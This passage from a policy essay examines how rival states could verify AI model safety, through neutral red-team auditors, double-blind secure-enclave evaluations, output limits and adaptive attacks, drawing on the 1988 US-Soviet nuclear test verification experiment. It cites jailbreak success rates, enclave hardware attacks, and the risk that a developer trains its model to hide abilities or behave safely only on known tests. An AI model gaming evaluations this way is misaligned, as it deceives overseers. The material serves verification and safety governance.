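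The Americans favoured a system called CORRTEX, which required an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb. Soviet experts preferred to measure the tremors from many miles away, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) explained. Since CORRTEX would bring foreigners to the test site, the dispute was partly about access, much like one between white-box and black-box testing.

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out the methods. Each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site. During the preparations, 34 American technicians worked at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Central Asia. Soviet scientists went to Nevada, where six of them attended three other American tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*.

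The first explosion of this Joint Verification Experiment took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk in September. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), scientists from both countries would measure the explosions and discuss the results. The Nevada test cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own rig to drill the hole at Semipalatinsk.

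The comparison made it possible to agree on the treaty's verification rules, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The new rules allowed both methods. One participant quoted by the center thought the two sides had come to trust each other by working step by step.

American and Chinese testers could hold a similar trial on a model that neither country needs to protect, such as one with published weights. Suppose a neutral party planted 20 faults in a copy, and each country's team found about 8 with black-box access and 16 with white-box access. The governments could then use measured detection rates of about 40% and 80% instead of guesses, and the host would know how much reassurance it could offer by granting deeper access.

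The results would look too good if the planted faults were easier to find than real ones, and too bad if the teams withheld their best attacks, which neither would have much reason to show a rival in a demonstration. The nuclear scientists had an easier task because an explosion has a definite size, whoever measures it. They also had more than two years between the first explosion and the treaty's entry into force. AI developers would replace their leading models several times in such a period, so a trial would have to settle how to test models in general rather than one particular model.

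### Comparing two teams' results

In the nuclear experiment, both sides measured the same explosion with their own equipment. Separate AI teams would attack the same model with their own methods. The audit framework of Brundage and colleagues relies on the same idea at its highest level, which requires several independently selected teams. The overlap between two teams' lists of faults gives an estimate of how many faults both have missed.

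Ecologists estimate a fish population by marking the fish from one catch, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many faults a model has. Suppose American testers find 12 faults, neutrals find 10, and 6 are on both lists. The neutrals found half of the faults that the Americans found, so they probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. If only 2 faults were on both lists, the estimate would be 60, with about 40 not yet found. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* faults and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*.

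The estimate will be too low if both teams find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, which is likely if they have read the same research or use the same software. It is useless when neither team finds anything, as may often happen with disqualifying faults. In that case, the governments could still compare the teams' lists of minor faults. If the lists hardly overlap, neither team has searched the model thoroughly, and both governments should give less weight to the finding that it has no disqualifying faults.

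The method also depends on the teams not helping each other. Each could give both governments an encrypted copy of its findings before the comparison and release the key afterwards, so that neither could secretly add a fault it had learned about from the other. The host would have to accept visits from two teams, and someone would have to pay for both.

### Can a rival hire its own neutrals?

Baker and colleagues mention a possible compromise in a single sentence, "a national verification office that hires citizens of third-party countries to conduct interviews". They mean interviews with an AI company's staff, not attacks on its models, but a government might be tempted to use such an office for both. The US government, for example, would run its office and pay the staff, but the people who entered a Chinese laboratory might be Brazilian, Swiss or Singaporean.

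These testers would be neutral only in that they owed no national loyalty to either side. The American government would still employ them and could ask them for everything they had seen, so China would have little reason to think its secrets were any safer with them than with Americans.

Interviews carry less risk than red-teaming because the two states can agree on a short list of questions in advance, so the interviewer learns little beyond the answers. Red-teamers can't be limited to an agreed list because they have to follow up whatever they find.

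Washington would also lose something. Foreign citizens seldom get American security clearances, so the office could not easily pass on the secret tips that are one of the main advantages of a rival's team. And other countries would probably give the office's accusations little more weight than they give other American accusations.

The office would be most useful to Washington as a way to recruit talented red-teamers from outside the United States. The office might also help if Beijing's objection to American citizens in its laboratories were mainly about appearances. But if Beijing is worried about espionage, the office would have to answer to both governments, which would make it an ordinary neutral auditor.

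### Deadlock, leaks and deference

Deadlock is the main danger for a joint agency, because neither country's members can outvote the other's. Deadlock often led the supervisory commission in Korea to submit two reports. If the Chinese members refused to endorse a damning report on a Chinese model, there might be no report.

Other countries could still learn something from a deadlock. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 Chinese models are faulty and that the agency's American testers find faults in 180 of them. The Chinese members reject half of these findings, and the American members refuse to clear 5% of the models in which the testers found nothing. The agency would then deadlock over 131 models, 96 of them faulty, so news of a deadlock should raise the estimated chance that a model is faulty from 30% to 73%. If the Americans instead refused to clear 30% of the models in which the testers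 found nothing, a deadlock would raise that chance only to about 38%. Other countries can therefore draw a conclusion from a deadlock only if the agency announces it and its members object sparingly.

A neutral team with an observer limits deadlock best, because the observer can complain but cannot block the report. Separate teams can also publish without each other's signatures, but their findings may contradict each other. A joint agency could reduce deadlock as ABACC does, by having an outside body reach its own conclusion.

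Leaks from a joint agency would also be worst if the rival's nationals had white-box access. On the earlier figures, China would lose 60 units by giving American testers that access, even if they formally worked for the agency, because it could not stop them from talking once they got home.

With an observer, China faces two possible leaks. The neutrals have a 10% chance of passing on white-box knowledge worth 60 units, and the observer will certainly report home. If what the observer sees is worth 3 units, China's expected loss is those 3 plus a tenth of the other 57, or 8.7. China would lose 10 to an American black-box team. With separate teams, black-box access for the Americans and white-box access for the neutrals, it would lose 10 plus a tenth of the remaining 50, or 15. The observer is therefore the safest of the three options for China, but only if what the observer sees is worth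 less than about 4.4 of the 60 units.

The amount of information released is negotiable and can range from a bare yes or no about compliance to everything the test produces. Baker and colleagues note that human auditors who design new tests as they go need to see intermediate results, which can give away secrets. They also mention physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it. The chemical treaty's observer, by contrast, can telephone the embassy throughout. For an unreleased model, China might reasonably insist that an American observer wait until the test ends to report home.

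Neutrals in a mixed team may also defer to whichever side argues more forcefully. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious, and much less often when they could write their answers in private. It is far less obvious whether a chatbot's reply would help somebody make a weapon, so neutrals may find it hard to contradict an American weapons scientist who insists that it would.

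Deference can waste most of the benefit of having neutrals. In the earlier example, an accusation from a neutral raised Brazil's estimate of the chance of a fault to 90%, while one from Americans who sometimes invented faults raised it only to 51%. If the neutrals adopted the American verdict half the time, their accusation would raise the estimate only to 60%. Clean reports could also become less credible if China's engineers had more influence over the neutrals, since the engineers would be in the building every day and could offer an explanation for anything the team found.

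Separate teams limit deference best, because the neutrals commit to their findings before they hear what the Americans found. A neutral team with an observer can get some of the same protection if each member rates a fault in writing before anyone discusses it, and if the report includes the observer's recommendations and the team's reasons for accepting or rejecting them. In a joint agency, the same people would have to keep working together, so a tester who gave way once would probably find it harder to hold out the next time.

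## Can a neutral run attacks that the rival has designed?

Every mixed team puts somebody from the rival state close to the host's model, if only as an observer. The two states could instead keep the rival's experts away and have a neutral auditor run the attacks they design. For example, American red-teamers could write prompts meant to break a Chinese model, and the auditor would run them on a sealed computer without showing them to the Chinese developer. The Americans would learn which attacks had worked and little else.

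The neutral would benefit from the rival's motive and intelligence. If American agencies suspected that a Chinese model would help with a particular pathogen, American experts could design a test for it without revealing the source of their suspicion. Brazil would also have better reason to believe the result, because Washington could not simply invent a successful attack. No two states are known to have tried this, but AI companies and evaluators have tried several parts of the arrangement.

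### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the neutral is a team from Singapore. China first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, so it cannot swap in another model later. The test then has six steps.

1. American experts write their attacks, with a rule for scoring each one, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each attack. Anyone who has the attack can compute this short string, but nobody can work back from the string to the attack. The Americans add random characters to each attack first, so that China cannot guess a likely prompt and check it against the fingerprint. Washington now knows the attacks, while China and the neutral know only that a fixed set exists.
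2. The neutral reads the attacks and checks that they stay within the agreed scope, such as help with biological weapons. It rejects any that probe for something else. The neutral now knows the attacks too, and China knows only that they are in scope.
3. Chinese and American engineers inspect the program that will put the attacks to the model, score the answers and erase everything afterwards. All three parties now know how the test will work and what it will release. China still has not seen the attacks, and neither the Americans nor the neutral have seen the weights.
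4. China sends its encrypted weights, and Washington its encrypted attacks, into a secure enclave, which is computing equipment designed so that each party can contribute secret material and only agreed results come out. The program checks both against their fingerprints and runs the attacks. Nobody learns anything new at this stage, including the neutral that looks after the machine.
5. The enclave releases the agreed results, such as a pass or fail for each attack, with a digital signature that identifies the program. Washington and the neutral can match each result to an attack. China learns that attack 212 worked, but not what it was.
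6. Washington reveals the attacks that worked, and China recomputes their fingerprints to confirm that the Americans have not changed them. China now knows enough to repair the fault. It still does not know the attacks that failed, which Washington can use again on the next model.

The fingerprints prevent Washington from cheating by replacing an approved attack with one that is out of scope, or by writing a more damning attack after seeing the results.

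Keeping the attacks secret until the end prevents China from cheating. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew a test's content could train its model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely, on that test alone. The tests themselves may also be dangerous. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge. The neutral would therefore need staff whom both governments trusted to read such tests.

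### How a secure enclave works

Encryption can protect data in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves, is meant to protect data during that work. As Baker and colleagues describe it, each party encrypts its data so that only one specific program on specific hardware can use it, and each can study the program beforehand. The hardware is supposed to run the program faithfully and without leaks. A digital signature then confirms that the results came from that program.

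Both parties need proof of what the machine is running. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip for signing messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, it fingerprints each layer of its software and signs the list of fingerprints. China and the United States would each compare the list with the software they had agreed on, and send their secrets only if everything matched. The chip encrypts the enclave's working memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, but has no other special power over it.

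Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Each sends their balance to the enclave, which outputs who has more, deletes both figures and shuts down. The millionaires can read the enclave's whole program in advance because only the balances are secret.

Testing an AI model is harder because the developer's code for running it may contain trade secrets too. If China hid that code, Washington could not rule out that the code would copy the attacks and send them to Beijing. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer black out parts of the code, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

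Large models also need many chips working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how recent Nvidia chips encrypt the links between them, so that one enclave can span several chips.

### What 500 results can give away

China would be letting the Americans put secret questions to a secret model, and they might try to extract more than the agreement allows. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues mainly propose restricting what the enclave releases. If the Americans submit 500 attacks and the enclave releases only a pass or fail for each, they receive at most 500 bits, about as much data as a 60-character line of text. If it released 500 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, they would receive a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, which they could use to distill the model. Releasing only the number of attacks that worked would give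 them at most 9 bits.

Five hundred bits could not hold a useful share of a frontier model's weights, but they could hold a password or an encryption key. The program must therefore also prevent the tests from reaching anything they do not need. Baker and colleagues suggest a rule that the tests can run the model but cannot freely read individual weights.

Even a single bit of output can be valuable to the rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of a test that checks whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in the host's armed forces. No output limit can prevent this, because the pass or fail result is itself the secret, so a neutral has to read the attacks before running them. The Oxford report also suggests having the rival declare what each test is for, then having somebody replace random parts of the test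 with openly developed material. If the test then behaves very differently, the declaration was probably false.

China could demand to read the attacks itself, but Baker and colleagues note that this would make the test easier to cheat.

### Attackers who cannot see the answers

An output limit protects the host by withholding the model's responses, which good attackers use most. A red-teamer who reads a refusal can see that one word triggered it and rewrite the prompt. Anyone writing a fixed list of prompts has to guess every refusal in advance.

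Recent figures suggest this is a serious handicap. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites defences that seemed to stop nearly every attack in fixed tests but that adaptive attackers beat more than 90% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), automated attackers succeeded in 69% of a selected group of cases, and human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that adaptive human testers succeeded 36.2% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. The rate fell to 11.7% after retraining, and to 7.1% when a monitor was also added.

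These figures measure how often attacks succeed, not the chance of finding a disqualifying fault. They probably also overstate the problem for a rival's secret list. Many fixed tests are public, so developers can tune their defences to them, whereas China would never have seen the American attacks. The Americans could also develop their list by attacking Chinese models already on the market. Old attacks can also remain useful, as a replay of successful attacks from a Gray Swan contest showed.

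Still, the Americans would learn less if they couldn't question the model directly. Suppose they would find 60% of disqualifying faults by questioning it, as in the earlier examples, but only 40% with their fixed list of attacks. If the chance of a fault was 30% beforehand, a clean report would lower it to 20.5% instead of 14.6%. The Americans would be no better off than with the possibly captured neutral auditor in the earlier example.

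### Letting the attackers adapt

The simplest remedy is to run the test in several rounds with a fixed total number of results. The Americans might submit 100 attacks, study the results, write 100 more, and continue until they had used all 500. In each round they would publish new fingerprints and the neutral would check the scope, but the program could stay the same. The results would still total at most 500 bits, although each bit might be more useful to the Americans because they could base new attacks on earlier results.

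Slightly more detailed results could help an attacker a great deal. Suppose an attack needs the right combination of three ingredients, each with ten options. With only a pass or fail, the Americans might have to try all 1,000 combinations. If the enclave also reported how many ingredients were right, they would need no more than 30 attempts, because they could settle one ingredient at a time. Each score would take two bits instead of one, so 500 scores would carry at most 1,000 bits. Results from real models are less tidy, but an attacker could still use a score that separated a flat refusal from a partial answer to decide which ideas to pursue.

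The allowance could also be much larger than 500. Pass-or-fail results for 12,000 attempts, as many as contestants made on one model in a Gray Swan contest, would take up 1,500 bytes, less than one 2,000-token transcript. China might reasonably allow that many attempts, or let the Americans choose ten transcripts to read in full, 2% of the million tokens.

Another remedy is to put human auditors beside the model and control what they can tell anyone. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a neutral data centre where both states have checked the equipment, the staff and the physical security. The host would approve each piece of material the auditors saw. For each judgement, the auditors would send out one bit indicating whether the model complied. The report suggests they might even do this with a flag visible from far outside the building. Controlled access has some precedent,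 since Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

The auditors would still remember what they had seen. The Oxford report suggests banning them for some years from working for any state or major AI company. In an extreme case, they might live and work at a sealed site for years. The report says this would be unworkable in most situations but might save an important agreement in a crisis. An auditor could also examine the most sensitive material early in a posting and do less sensitive work for the rest of it, so that the early secrets had time to go out of date.

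This would allow even American experts to question a Chinese model directly without immediately reporting everything to Washington. But the few people talented enough for the work might not accept such terms. A few months of isolation might be enough to protect some secrets, because developers replace their models quickly, but a training method could stay useful for much longer.

AI auditors could avoid the problem of memory. An American AI agent would enter the enclave and question the Chinese model for thousands of turns, changing its approach as it went. The program would then release the pass or fail results and erase the agent's memory and the transcripts. *Conditional Recall* (2025) observes that people cannot prove they have forgotten something, and that software could keep hidden copies unless technology such as an enclave enforced the deletion. In *AI Verification is needed for the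 US & China to pace AI*, the hardware engineering company Amodo lists memory wipes among the tools it is developing.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. The 69% success rate for automated attackers also dates from 2025, and they have probably narrowed the gap with human testers since. AI agents now look like the most promising way to combine adaptive attacks with a small output.

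However, China would have to let a skilled hacking agent run beside its weights and trust the enclave to keep them apart. The United States might not want to run its best model on a machine it did not control, though it could instead give secret instructions to a model with published weights. Erasing the transcripts would also destroy the evidence of how thoroughly the agent had attacked the model. The program could release the number of attempts, and the neutral could first have the agent attack a model with planted faults to measure what share of them the agent finds.

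### What the pilots kept secret

The first practical trial took place in 2024, when OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's secret tests.

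Each organisation put its material on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format. A researcher could use the fakes to write the evaluation program without seeing the model or the questions, though the model's design was not hidden. Both organisations then read and approved the program, the enclave ran it, and only the researcher who had proposed the test received the results. Creating and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds of waiting for the computers.

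The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it without handing their material to each other, but not that either would trust the method with a real secret. Harack wrote in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today", but five questions to an old model are weak evidence for that claim. OpenMined itself says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial did not reach the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

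Google DeepMind and its partners piloted double-blind evaluations in August 2026, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined adds that Google could not see the model's responses either.

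Four features of these tests would be unacceptable or insufficient between rival states.

- Google developed the model, ran the cloud service that housed the enclave, and supplied the services that signed and verified the proof of what the enclave was running.
- Some of Google's code was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI could not inspect everything and accepted this.
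- AVERI's staff read the model's answers and judged them. This did little harm with a released model, but it means that the test did not try out a strict output limit.
- The model was small enough to run on a single Nvidia chip.

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges the first two problems and describes plans to work on them. It also reports that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. Both would take longer between governments, but one standing agreement could settle most of the terms for many tests. The paper's tests also gave Singapore's institute some experience with the method, which strengthens its case as a possible neutral.

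Other researchers have worked on showing the result to outsiders. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype, tried on Meta's Llama-3.1, that publishes signed results in a public registry so that users can check that the model they are using passed. Brazil could use such a registry without trusting either Washington or Beijing to report the result accurately. NIST, the US standards agency, already has an agreement with OpenMined to use the underlying software in evaluations.

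### If somebody breaks the enclave

A neutral cannot forge the enclave's signature, so Washington has less reason to fear that China has captured the neutral, but it has to worry about the hardware. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, defeated enclaves on Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips with physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they expect whoever runs the machine to guard it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access.

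The danger is greater when the attacker is a state. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but it might be foolhardy to bet on it against a determined United States or China. Baker and colleagues also describe a mixed record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security device with a high security certification. They add that a state may distrust whoever designed or made the chips. China would worry about American chips, and the United States about Huawei's.

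China could break the enclave to read the American attacks or forge a passing result, and the United States could break it to copy the weights, which no visiting tester could memorise. Neither state should therefore keep the machine. Chuang and colleagues say the main practical defence is to know where the machine is and that it is physically secure, so the neutral would also have to guard it. In the Oxford report's neutral data centre, both states would watch the machine too, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machine's memory in an emergency.

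A forged pass would affect Washington's estimate in the same way as a captured auditor. If Washington put the chance of forgery at 20%, the attacks would again have to find 75% of disqualifying faults to match its own team. A fixed list of attacks would be unlikely to find that many, so adaptive attacks matter more as the hardware becomes less trustworthy.

States could build better hardware just for this testing. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. A testing centre might need a thousand, which would cost $30 million. Designing more secure chips would cost extra and take years. The two states could dismantle a random sample of the chips to look for tampering. Amodo reports that the start-up Lucid Computing already runs a test site where a government-funded red team attacks verification equipment and publishes its findings,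 including the failures.

### When the rival keeps its best attacks back

Under the procedure, the Americans would show their attacks to a neutral, and show China those that work. Once China has repaired the fault that an attack exploits, the attack may be useless against China's other models too. A leak from the neutral could expose all the attacks. Even if the United States wanted the Chinese model to be safe, it might submit its second-best attacks and save the best for an emergency. The temptation to hold attacks back would be weakest for dangers that threaten both countries.

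Suppose that all the American attacks together would find 60% of disqualifying faults, but those that Washington is willing to submit would find only 30%. If none of the submitted attacks worked, the chance that the model had a disqualifying fault would still be about 23%. Washington would know that the test had been weak, but Brazil might assume that the Americans had submitted all their attacks and put the chance at 14.6%.

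The two states could limit how much they reveal by taking part. They could let the neutral's staff read the attacks only inside the guarded data centre, and the neutral could first describe a successful attack to China in general terms. If that was enough for a repair, the United States would not have to reveal the exact wording. But a developer often needs the exact attack to confirm that a repair works. Without it, the developer might have to send the repaired model back to the data centre and have the neutral run the attack again.

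### Disputed results

With a strict output limit, another AI model inside the enclave would usually decide whether each answer counts as a failure. Such judges make mistakes, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* recommends using several different ones along with some human checks. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of harmless answers, a sound model that faced 500 attacks would get about five failures, with a 99% chance of at least one. A single failure should therefore lead to a closer look rather than an automatic ban.

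The program could first repeat the attack ten times, which would add at most ten bits. If the model gave a dangerous answer in eight of the ten, the failure would probably be real. The neutral could then read the transcripts that the judge had marked as dangerous. Even ten would total only 20,000 tokens, and the Americans would not need to see them. If the neutral's experts could not agree whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, American and Chinese specialists might have to read that one transcript together.

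Baker and colleagues list further steps a state could take when signs of a violation are ambiguous. It could ask for clarification, then for a focused investigation, then for more intrusive checks on the disputed matter. After that, it could demand a temporary pause in the use of some computing equipment or impose a partial penalty. For an unreleased model, the two states could agree that the developer would delay the release until the neutral had ruled on the disputed answers. The neutral would have a deadline of perhaps two weeks, so that the rival could not use a string of doubtful failures to hold back a competitor.
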